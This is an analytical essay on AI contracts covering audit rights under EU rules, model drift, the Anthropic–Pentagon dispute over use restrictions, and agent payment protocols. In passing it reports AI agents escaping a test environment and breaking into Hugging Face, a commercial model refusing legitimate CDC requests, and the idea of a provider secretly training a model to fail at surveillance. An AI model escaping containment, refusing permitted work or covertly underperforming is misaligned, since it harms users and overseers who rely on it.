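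If the audit finds defects, the city sets a reasonable deadline for fixing them. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default, meaning it has failed to perform the contract. The clauses contain no liability terms, so the main contract must specify whether the city can claim damages, withhold payment or end the contract. An indemnity in the clauses covers intellectual property and data protection claims, but not an ordinary claim over a wrongly refused benefit.

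The supplier's duty to fix defects applies if it breaches "this article", which read literally means only the article on audits. A supplier could argue that, because it cooperated fully with the audit, it has no deadline for fixing bias that the auditor found in its system. It seems better to read the duty as applying to any breach of the agreement, since the supplier must fix the "defects identified" in a report that covers the whole agreement. A separate article also requires immediate corrective action whenever the supplier has reason to think the system breaches the clauses. The city should still replace "this article" with "the Agreement" before signing.

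The definition of a substantial modification is a bigger problem. A change counts as substantial only if the supplier's original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. Often, the only way to know whether a change affects compliance is to test the changed system. The supplier also has to do a new assessment only for substantial modifications that it makes itself, so it could argue that an update by its model provider doesn't count. The clauses also do not require the supplier to give notice before a change.

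### What a bank's contract must contain

Financial firms have less choice about their contract terms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. It regulates how financial firms buy information technology services, which would normally include a rented AI model.

If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the bank monitor the supplier continuously. Advisera's *Article 30*, which reproduces the provision, lists "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, a third party it appoints and the financial regulator. No other contractual arrangement may impede these rights. The supplier must also cooperate when the bank runs a threat-led penetration test, a simulated attack modelled on real attackers. The contract therefore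 gives audit rights to the regulator, which is not a party to it, but not to the bank's customers.

In a question published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, a firm described the word "unrestricted" as "very troublesome" and asked how to reconcile it with more detailed rules that simply require access and audit rights.

Britain has similar rules. According to Reed and colleagues, the Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to ensure that outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect their work, cooperate with the regulator, and give access to data and premises. These rules led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. A supplier could refuse an ordinary customer the same terms and keep selling to everyone else, but if it refused them to financial firms, it would lose the whole sector.

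But the contract doesn't relieve the bank of its own duties. It can allocate tasks and information rights, but *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out that it can't change the legal role that the AI Act gives a party based on the facts.

### What the bank can inspect at a model provider

Read literally, "unrestricted" access might include a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The providers' standard terms offer far less access than this.

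Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) gives customers outside auditors' reports on request, such as a SOC 2 report on security and related controls. A customer may also conduct its own audit, normally at its own expense and at most once in twelve months. The audit covers Anthropic's controls and its compliance with the addendum. Anthropic and the customer must agree on the audit's scope and duration, but the addendum has no procedure for resolving disagreements about them.

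OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) allows an audit only as far as data protection law requires, at most once a year, and only where necessary to confirm that OpenAI processes data as promised. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead.

A bank could use these rights to learn who at the provider can read its customers' data, but not how often the model misjudges a loan application. The standard terms also wouldn't satisfy DORA for a critical function, so the bank would need a separate agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that such agreements specify what auditors may examine and provide for quick escalation and independent mediation, so that a dispute over scope doesn't delay the audit.

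Outsiders may see little even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

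### Certificates and pooled audits

A large provider could not host a separate audit team from every customer. If 40 banks each visited once a year, a new team would arrive about every nine days. EU rules therefore allow substitutes for individual audits, including certificates, the provider's own audit reports and pooled audits, in which several financial firms inspect a shared supplier together (Advisera, *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*). Over time, a firm may not rely solely on certificates or the provider's reports.

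A certificate can reasonably replace the bank's own inspection of passwords, staff vetting and backups, since these are much the same for every customer. The bank still needs a test of loan decisions, because the result depends on its own instructions, data and applicants. Pooled audits could help more than a certificate here, because banks could share the cost of a large set of test applications and each add cases from its own business.

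### Testing a model from the outside

An auditor without access to a model's weights or training data can still send it inputs and study its answers. Goyal and colleagues measured how much this lack of access limits an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each one's access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries it could make and its computing power.

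One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. In tests on 1,650 small models built for the experiment, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the models' internals. A bank that wants to know whether a model favours men over women can therefore make up for some missing access by running more tests.

In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. Access was decisive here, and the model's early internal layers helped most. Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four large language models. Access to the first internal layer made a large difference, and further layers added little.

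The fairness and manipulation results come from models far smaller than a commercial one, so the effects may differ in size in a commercial model. They still suggest that the city should submit test claims itself through the live system, preferably without announcing them. If it instead emails 1,000 test claims to the supplier and gets back a spreadsheet, it can't easily check that the answers came from the system in use.

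### When the model changes after the audit

An audit describes the system on the day of the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined how long such a result lasts. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much, based on descriptions that differed only in the founder's name and university. The study used 248,400 requests over 13 months.

Facchini tested four models in September 2025. Within a year, providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same date-stamped name. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, with identical prompts, the difference was €12,966, and founders with French names no longer had an advantage over those with White American names.

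This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. When Facchini treated each founder name as one observation, the changes were statistically significant together but not individually. The 2025 records also don't identify the version that produced the answers, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model or the software around it changed. But the university premium barely moved between two tests five weeks apart, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

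Replacing a model can reduce one bias while increasing another. DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,400 more than other funded founders. Its successor reduced that gap to €9,400 but increased the elite founders' advantage in funding rates from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who rechecked only the funding amounts would have reported an improvement.

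Facchini also read the providers' contracts and documentation in October 2026 and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to it. Notice periods appear mostly in documentation, which the provider can edit.

| Provider or host | Stated notice before retiring a generally available model | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
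| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date on record for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still in service |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for GPT-4.1. In October 2026, Google also began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. It announced the change in a changelog, and customers could keep using the old name.

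*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises customers to update their due-diligence file when the model version changes, which they can do only if they know about the change. The city should therefore require its supplier to record the model version with every output, give notice before switching models, and repeat the acceptance test before the new version handles real claims. The supplier can't promise more notice than it gets from its own provider, and the chain of providers may be long. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found an average of four subcontractors per contract.

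A buyer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem, because it holds the weights and decides when to replace them. But it has to maintain the model itself, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones.

### How little a clean test proves

A bank has to test its system on past or invented applications and hope that future ones are similar, whereas the parties to a lawsuit can sample a fixed set of documents.

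Suppose the bank tests 3,000 applications and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, but that could still mean almost 500 errors a year in 500,000 applications.

The result is much weaker for small groups. If recent immigrants make up 1% of applicants, the sample contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 decisions are correct, the error rate for this group could be nearly 10%, or about 475 wrong decisions among the 5,000 recent immigrants who apply each year. The bank could separately test 3,000 applications from recent immigrants, but it would first have to suspect that this group was at risk. An AI agent is even harder to test, because its later steps depend on how other people and systems respond.

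### Whether providers will promise performance

Reed and colleagues expect providers to resist contractual promises about how agents perform, because the main risk is an action that nobody can predict. This reasoning is convincing for a promise that an agent will never do a particular thing, but weaker for a promise about how often it will. A provider can estimate a rate without predicting each event, as insurers do with house fires. The EU model clauses already allow for rate thresholds in the supplier's tests before delivery.

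A provider could object that an agent, unlike a house, can change its behaviour after an update, and that the rate depends on how the customer uses the agent. Limiting the promise to an agreed test on a named version would answer most of this objection. The British outsourcing terms avoid it because a supplier can disclose problems and open its records without predicting anything. This may be why regulators have had more success with information rights than with guarantees of results.

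Information rights have limits too. Even where confidentiality is no obstacle, Reed and colleagues point out, customers may not know what to ask for.

### Audit rights as a substitute for an indemnity

A supplier that won't accept more liability may offer more inspection instead. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’*, which describes a report by the law firm, lists audit rights among the controls that banks should consider alongside liability terms. It argues that AI can justify higher liability because a failure may be systemic rather than isolated. For example, a faulty model update can affect every customer at once. Pinsent Masons adds that it can be hard to detect when a model degrades gradually.

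Suppliers respond that AI is just another part of their technology and that the normal liability cap should apply. The firm expects them to settle for layered caps, with a higher cap for certain AI losses.

The systemic argument also weakens the case for relying on an indemnity. Suppose a faulty update costs 50 banks €4 million each, and their common supplier has agreed to indemnify them in full but can raise only €60 million. Each bank recovers 30% of its loss. An audit that caught the fault beforehand would have been worth more to them than the indemnity.

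An annual audit would probably miss a harmful model update that arrives in March and does its damage in April, and the audit clause would not compensate the bank for the loss. The supplier may even argue that the bank had inspected and accepted the system. Audit rights can replace an indemnity fairly well for slow-changing matters that an inspector can see, such as who has access to data or whether a person approves refusals, but they are a poor replacement for liability for the model's errors.

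A contract could link the supplier's liability to testing. For example, the supplier could agree to repeat a fixed test after every model change and accept a higher liability cap for losses that occur after a failed or skipped test. The supplier would then have a reason to run the test even if the bank never sends an auditor.

### How often banks use their audit rights

Nobody seems to have published a count of audits under AI contracts. The closest evidence is the ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024), which covers all outsourcing by the euro area's largest banks. It records 29,022 contracts for critical functions at 109 banks. By the banks' own assessment, 3,507 of these did not comply with European outsourcing guidelines. About 60% of those 3,507 contracts (2,123) had not been audited in the previous three years, and 741 had not had a risk assessment.

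These figures describe the end of 2022, before DORA applied, and include many contracts between companies in the same banking group. The ECB gives no audit figures for the contracts that banks reported as compliant, so the 60% rate can't be applied to all contracts. Still, at least 7% of the critical contracts had gone three years without an audit, even though the banks had compliance departments and a supervisor asking for the data. A city with one procurement lawyer will probably audit its contracts less often.

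Cost explains some of this, but according to Reed and colleagues, close monitoring of a firm's AI also creates evidence of what the firm knew, which a regulator can later use against it. The firm can plead ignorance if it looks less closely. Finding a fault also helps a bank little if it can't change suppliers. In its next yearly analysis, based on end-2023 data, the ECB found that 82% of critical functions outsourced to external suppliers were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier.

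## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over permitted uses

A use restriction lets a supplier limit what its customer may do, unlike an audit clause, which lets the customer look into the supplier's affairs. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic tried to hold the US military to restrictions against using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, would accept no limits beyond those in law, and eventually excluded Claude from its supply chain.

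The dispute was a fairly favourable test of whether a supplier can govern AI use by contract, because both restrictions were already in force and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

### The restrictions and the demand to drop them

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon raised no security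 objection to these terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a new term that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine millions of such records into profiles of individuals, a task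 that would once have required many analysts.

According to the radio station WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said in February 2026 that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the department. The parties were arguing about residual control, the power to decide what a contract leaves open. "All lawful uses" lets the Pentagon decide whether a doubtful use is allowed, while a restriction on "mass surveillance" lets Anthropic at least argue about what counts as mass.

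Two incidents made this a practical worry for the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* argues that public statements about the raid gave Anthropic good reason to ask. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Still, a commander could reasonably not want to learn during an operation that a supplier has questions.

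### From ultimatum to appeal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth bars military contractors from any commercial activity with the company |
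| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk and notifies it |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| 26 March | The California judge suspends the measures challenged there |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation challenged there |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
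| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

In his ultimatum, Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. No American company had been designated a supply-chain risk before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

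The measures also affected companies that had no part in the negotiations. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government later interpreted the measures more narrowly. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers.

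### Why the two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had used two statutes, and each court reviewed one. The California court reviewed section 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin held that this definition covers covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly stated the terms on which it would do business.

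Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The restrictions had existed for two years without complaint, and the first orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, though the company had campaigned for AI safety for years.

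The appeals court accepted that explanation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term. He was applying a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. He held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

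The evidence about motive partly supports each side. The refusal clearly set off the dispute, since Anthropic had never lost a contract over its opinions alone. But a disagreement over one contract term does not explain why Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The government conceded in California that no statute allowed that order.

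Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

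The appeals ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force, and the California ruling set aside the other one. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's decision. Anthropic argued in its rehearing petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed that case as ongoing in November.

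Neither court ordered the Pentagon to accept the two restrictions, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. So even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect the company's right to refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon could still buy a model without those restrictions elsewhere.

### Whether a supplier's influence over its model is a security risk

The Pentagon at first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do so, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude Gov model, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or read the military's prompts. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it.

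The government then turned to a better argument, that Anthropic could build its own moral judgments into the next version. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and some of its restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the incident the government cited most, a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military could avoid new restrictions by staying on an old version, but Katsas replied that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

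Testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. As with the bank's loan decisions, a clean test can't rule out rare failures, and it would reveal almost nothing about a refusal triggered by an unusual situation nobody thought to test. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a broader argument for the Pentagon, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

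The problem with this argument is that it applies to every AI provider. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed in that it had told the Pentagon which uses it objected to. A provider that accepted "all lawful uses" and then secretly trained its model to fail at surveillance would be more dangerous, and no contract term would reveal this training.

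Anthropic's lawyer also argued that the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). An ordinary customer would do that, but it would not have kept Claude out of software that contractors supply to the military, so the Pentagon has a legitimate reason for some kind of exclusion. Lin thought the ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit majority instead accepted a "clean break", because examining each contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and expensive.

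### OpenAI's terms and the GSA clause

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and revised the surveillance wording a few days later. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts used across the government, proposed a standard AI clause. The table compares OpenAI's contract and the GSA clause with Anthropic's position.

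| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | GSA's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most national security uses allowed | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No specific limit |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance forbidden | Intentional domestic surveillance forbidden, consistent with applicable law | No specific limit |
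| Provider's technical control | Training only; no access after delivery | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety systems and has security-cleared staff involved | The model may not refuse work because of the provider's own discretionary policies |

OpenAI's weapons term adds little to existing rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen the contract. Even then, the term forbids only what the Pentagon's rules already forbade. The revised surveillance term is more specific and also covers personal data bought from brokers, but the Pentagon could still argue that surveillance was unintentional or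 that the listed laws permitted it.

*The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects to any limit that depends on legality, because its author doesn't expect this administration to follow the law carefully. An explicit ban on mass surveillance has an advantage even if officials do follow the law, because the supplier can object to the surveillance without first proving it illegal.

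In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, and the safety layer may be more useful than a stronger prohibition. If OpenAI really runs the model and controls the safety systems, it can block a request, which Anthropic can't do once Claude Gov is on the Pentagon's systems. However, under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of "manipulate", OpenAI's safety systems could also count as a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon came to dislike them.

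GSA's draft would rule out that kind of control. It would take precedence over a provider's commercial terms and make the contractor responsible for the provider's compliance, so a software firm reselling Claude or GPT would need matching promises from Anthropic or OpenAI. The ban on discretionary refusals would directly change how models behave, since a provider might have to train a separate version for the government. Someone would also have to decide which refusals are discretionary. A model might refuse to pick a bombing target because its provider disapproves or because it does it badly, and the two refusals could look identical.

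### Suing over a forbidden use, or blocking it

If an intelligence unit had used Claude Gov to compile profiles of a million Americans while Anthropic's restriction was in force, Anthropic would probably never have known. Claude Gov's monitor assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't stop anything. For this reason, Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit."

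If a whistleblower had told Anthropic, the company would still have needed evidence about classified work. Its agreement covering that platform might have been with the partner company, which would complicate a claim against the government. Contract claims against the United States mostly lead to awards of money and seldom to an order to stop. Anthropic would also have struggled to prove damages, because the people in the profiles suffered the harm.

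Private customers are easier to sue, but the terms may still be hard to enforce. A software licence usually relies on copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and someone who ignores them infringes. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer, and the law professor Mark Lemley argue that model weights and outputs are largely not copyrightable, so a provider may have nothing to license. The provider would then have only a contract, which does not bind a stranger who obtains the weights or outputs from someone else.

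Even a contract claim could fail, because federal copyright law can override state contract law when a term would create something like copyright by agreement. Henderson and Lemley find that federal laws against computer hacking and breaking digital locks offer providers limited help. They expect bans on building competing models to fare worse than bans on harmful uses. They also note that providers had suspended accounts for violations, but none had sought damages or a court order.

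They think there are good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, which can discourage honest research and restrict competition. They concede that providers would then have fewer tools against harmful misuse. They would prefer that legislators decide which uses to ban.

Some of their argument doesn't apply to the Pentagon, which negotiated its terms with lawyers and received the model under controlled conditions. But copyright still would not have helped Anthropic much against it, because when the federal government infringes a copyright, the owner can generally claim only compensation, not a court order to stop.

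This leaves technical enforcement, which doesn't require a court. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can suspend a customer's access. It can also withhold the next version or train the model to refuse certain requests. Suspension is the most effective against a customer who depends on the model, but it also cuts off the customer's legitimate work. Refusals are more selective, but a request often doesn't show who is making it or why. A request to match phone numbers to addresses looks the same whether the targets are foreign spies or American protesters, and an analyst can split a forbidden project into innocent-looking steps. Models can also refuse legitimate requests, as the CDC found in its public health work.

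The September ruling therefore leaves a supplier to the American military with two poor options. If it relies on the contract alone, it probably can't detect or stop a breach. If it builds the restriction into the model, the Pentagon has grounds to call the supplier a security risk. OpenAI avoids this problem only as long as the Pentagon tolerates its arrangement.

### Who spoke for the people at risk

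Anthropic's restrictions were meant to protect Americans from surveillance and to protect anyone an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake. None of these people took part in the negotiations, but other groups raised their interests in court. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief in the D.C. Circuit. Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs there. The court's list of supporters includes no organisation of foreign civilians. Groups that file such briefs can offer arguments, but they can't appeal if their side loses or object if it settles.

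An American under surveillance would have had little chance of enforcing the restriction herself. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let health clinics sue drug companies over pricing agreements with the government, even though the agreements were meant to lower the clinics' prices. A person protected by Anthropic's terms would find it at least as hard to sue. She might have a constitutional claim against the government, but she would first have to show that it had watched her, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had promised to tell her. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that they had been watched.

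Anthropic could also have given up the restrictions at any time. It had already agreed to drop most of the others, and on 4 March Michael thought the two sides were close to agreeing on the rest. They were settling the wording in private emails, which became public only because the talks failed and Anthropic sued. Even if Anthropic had won both restrictions, the Pentagon could still have used another company's model for the forbidden work. Hegseth had told Amodei that there were "many other vendors". An act of Congress banning the same uses would apply to any model the Pentagon bought, and could give the people affected a right to sue.

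## AI agents that buy from and sell to each other

Two AI agents can agree on a sale in seconds without a person reading anything, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over their contract for months, with lawyers reading every draft. Any limit on what the agents may agree to therefore has to be set beforehand, either in contracts their owners have accepted or in the software that handles the payment.

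Suppose the shop chain wants ten desk fans for its staff rooms. A manager tells the purchasing agent to buy them from any reputable merchant for no more than $50 each. The agent finds a merchant the chain has never dealt with, whose sales agent offers the fans for $40 each. The purchasing agent places the order and pays with the company credit card.

### The agreements behind one purchase

| Step | What happens | What governs it |
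|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager asks for ten fans | The chain's contract with the firm that supplies its agent |
| Authority | The agent gets permission to spend, within any limits the manager sets | That contract, the terms of the chain's digital wallet, and the law on when software binds its user |
| Order | The sales agent quotes a price and the purchasing agent accepts | The merchant's terms of sale, plus a marketplace's terms if the merchant sells through one |
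| Payment | The merchant charges the card | The chain's card agreement, the merchant's contract with its payment processor, and the card network's rules |
| Dispute | The chain asks for its money back | Whichever of these covers the failure |

No firm is a party to all of these agreements, and they can conflict. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes a customer whose contract with an agent operator allows automated purchasing, while the merchant's terms allow only orders started by a human. The marketplace may forbid automation it hasn't approved, and the AI provider may disclaim responsibility for the outcome. A customer could therefore use its agent exactly as the operator intended and still breach the merchant's terms.

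### When an agent's order binds its user

American law accepted contracts between machines long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, the agent's action must also be legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind. Neither statute gives a test for deciding whether an order the user never wanted is attributable to the user.

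Whether a human agent's order binds her employer depends on her authority. An employee told to buy ten fans has no actual authority to buy 1,000. Her employer may still have to pay if it led the merchant to believe she could place such an order, perhaps by making her head of purchasing. Lawyers call this apparent authority. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court would more likely treat it as a tool. The order would then be the chain's own, as if an employee had sent it from a faulty spreadsheet.

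The chain would have to argue mistake. One side's mistake seldom undoes a contract unless the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, and it is hard to say what a sales agent had reason to know. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one trading program to sell to others at about 250 times the market price. The majority based its decision on what the programmer had known. It found that he had not been aware of any such mistake and held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. Under UNCITRAL's draft rule, what the other party ought to have realised also counts, so the buyer would probably have a better chance.

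A merchant is just as likely to be held responsible for what its own agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### How Google's protocol records authority

Whether the chain authorised a purchase is easier to settle if someone recorded what it authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a technical standard for such records. Its central device is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the manager's absence works as follows:

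1. The agent works out what the manager wants and drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits on the purchase and the payment.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not a language model, shows the limits to the manager and gets his approval in signed form.
3. The merchant builds the checkout, listing the goods and the price, and signs it.
4. The agent prepares a "closed" Checkout Mandate and Payment Mandate for that exact checkout and signs both with its own key.
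5. The digital wallet, which AP2 calls the credential provider, compares the Payment Mandate with the manager's limits. If it complies, the wallet releases a means of payment.
6. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the manager's limits, and its processor charges the card. Signed receipts record the result.

If the manager is present, he approves the finished checkout himself, so nobody needs the open mandates.

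The closed Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these particular goods, and the closed Payment Mandate shows the wallet, the card network and the processor that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the goods or the price. An open Checkout Mandate that named the household product code would have kept the trade-strength drain cleaner off the shelf. A hash would not have, because the purchasing agent accepted the substitute before paying.

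AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so ordinary code has to do all the checking. An agent that has misread a web page can't make the wallet ignore a spending limit. But the first step still depends on the language model, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. If the agent drafts the wrong limit and the manager approves it, every later check will enforce that wrong limit.

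AP2 doesn't decide who bears a loss. Its mandates and receipts can show what the user and each firm saw, but it leaves outside its scope how to resolve a dispute, how long to keep the records and how to retrieve them. The first version of AP2 let merchants submit mandates as evidence when a customer disputed a charge, as the card network's rules allowed. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, that version also contained an illustrative liability table that distinguished wrong picks the user had approved from those the user had not. The AI agent would be liable only if an important decision it made turned out to be wrong. Since software has no money, the firm behind the agent would presumably have to pay, and its own contract probably caps what it owes.

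### The rival from OpenAI and Stripe

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, originally for purchases inside ChatGPT. After the user confirms a purchase in the chat, OpenAI has the merchant's payment processor issue a single-use token that is limited to one merchant, one checkout and a maximum amount, and that expires at a set time.

| | AP2 | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
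|---|---|---|
| Main record of authority | Mandates signed by the user or within limits the user approved | A single-use payment token |
| Purchases in the user's absence | Allowed within the approved limits | The original design has the user confirm each purchase |
| Link to the goods | A hash of the merchant's signed checkout | The token names the checkout; the merchant keeps the order |
| Who bears a loss | Card rules and the parties' contracts | Card rules and the parties' contracts; the merchant remains the seller of record |

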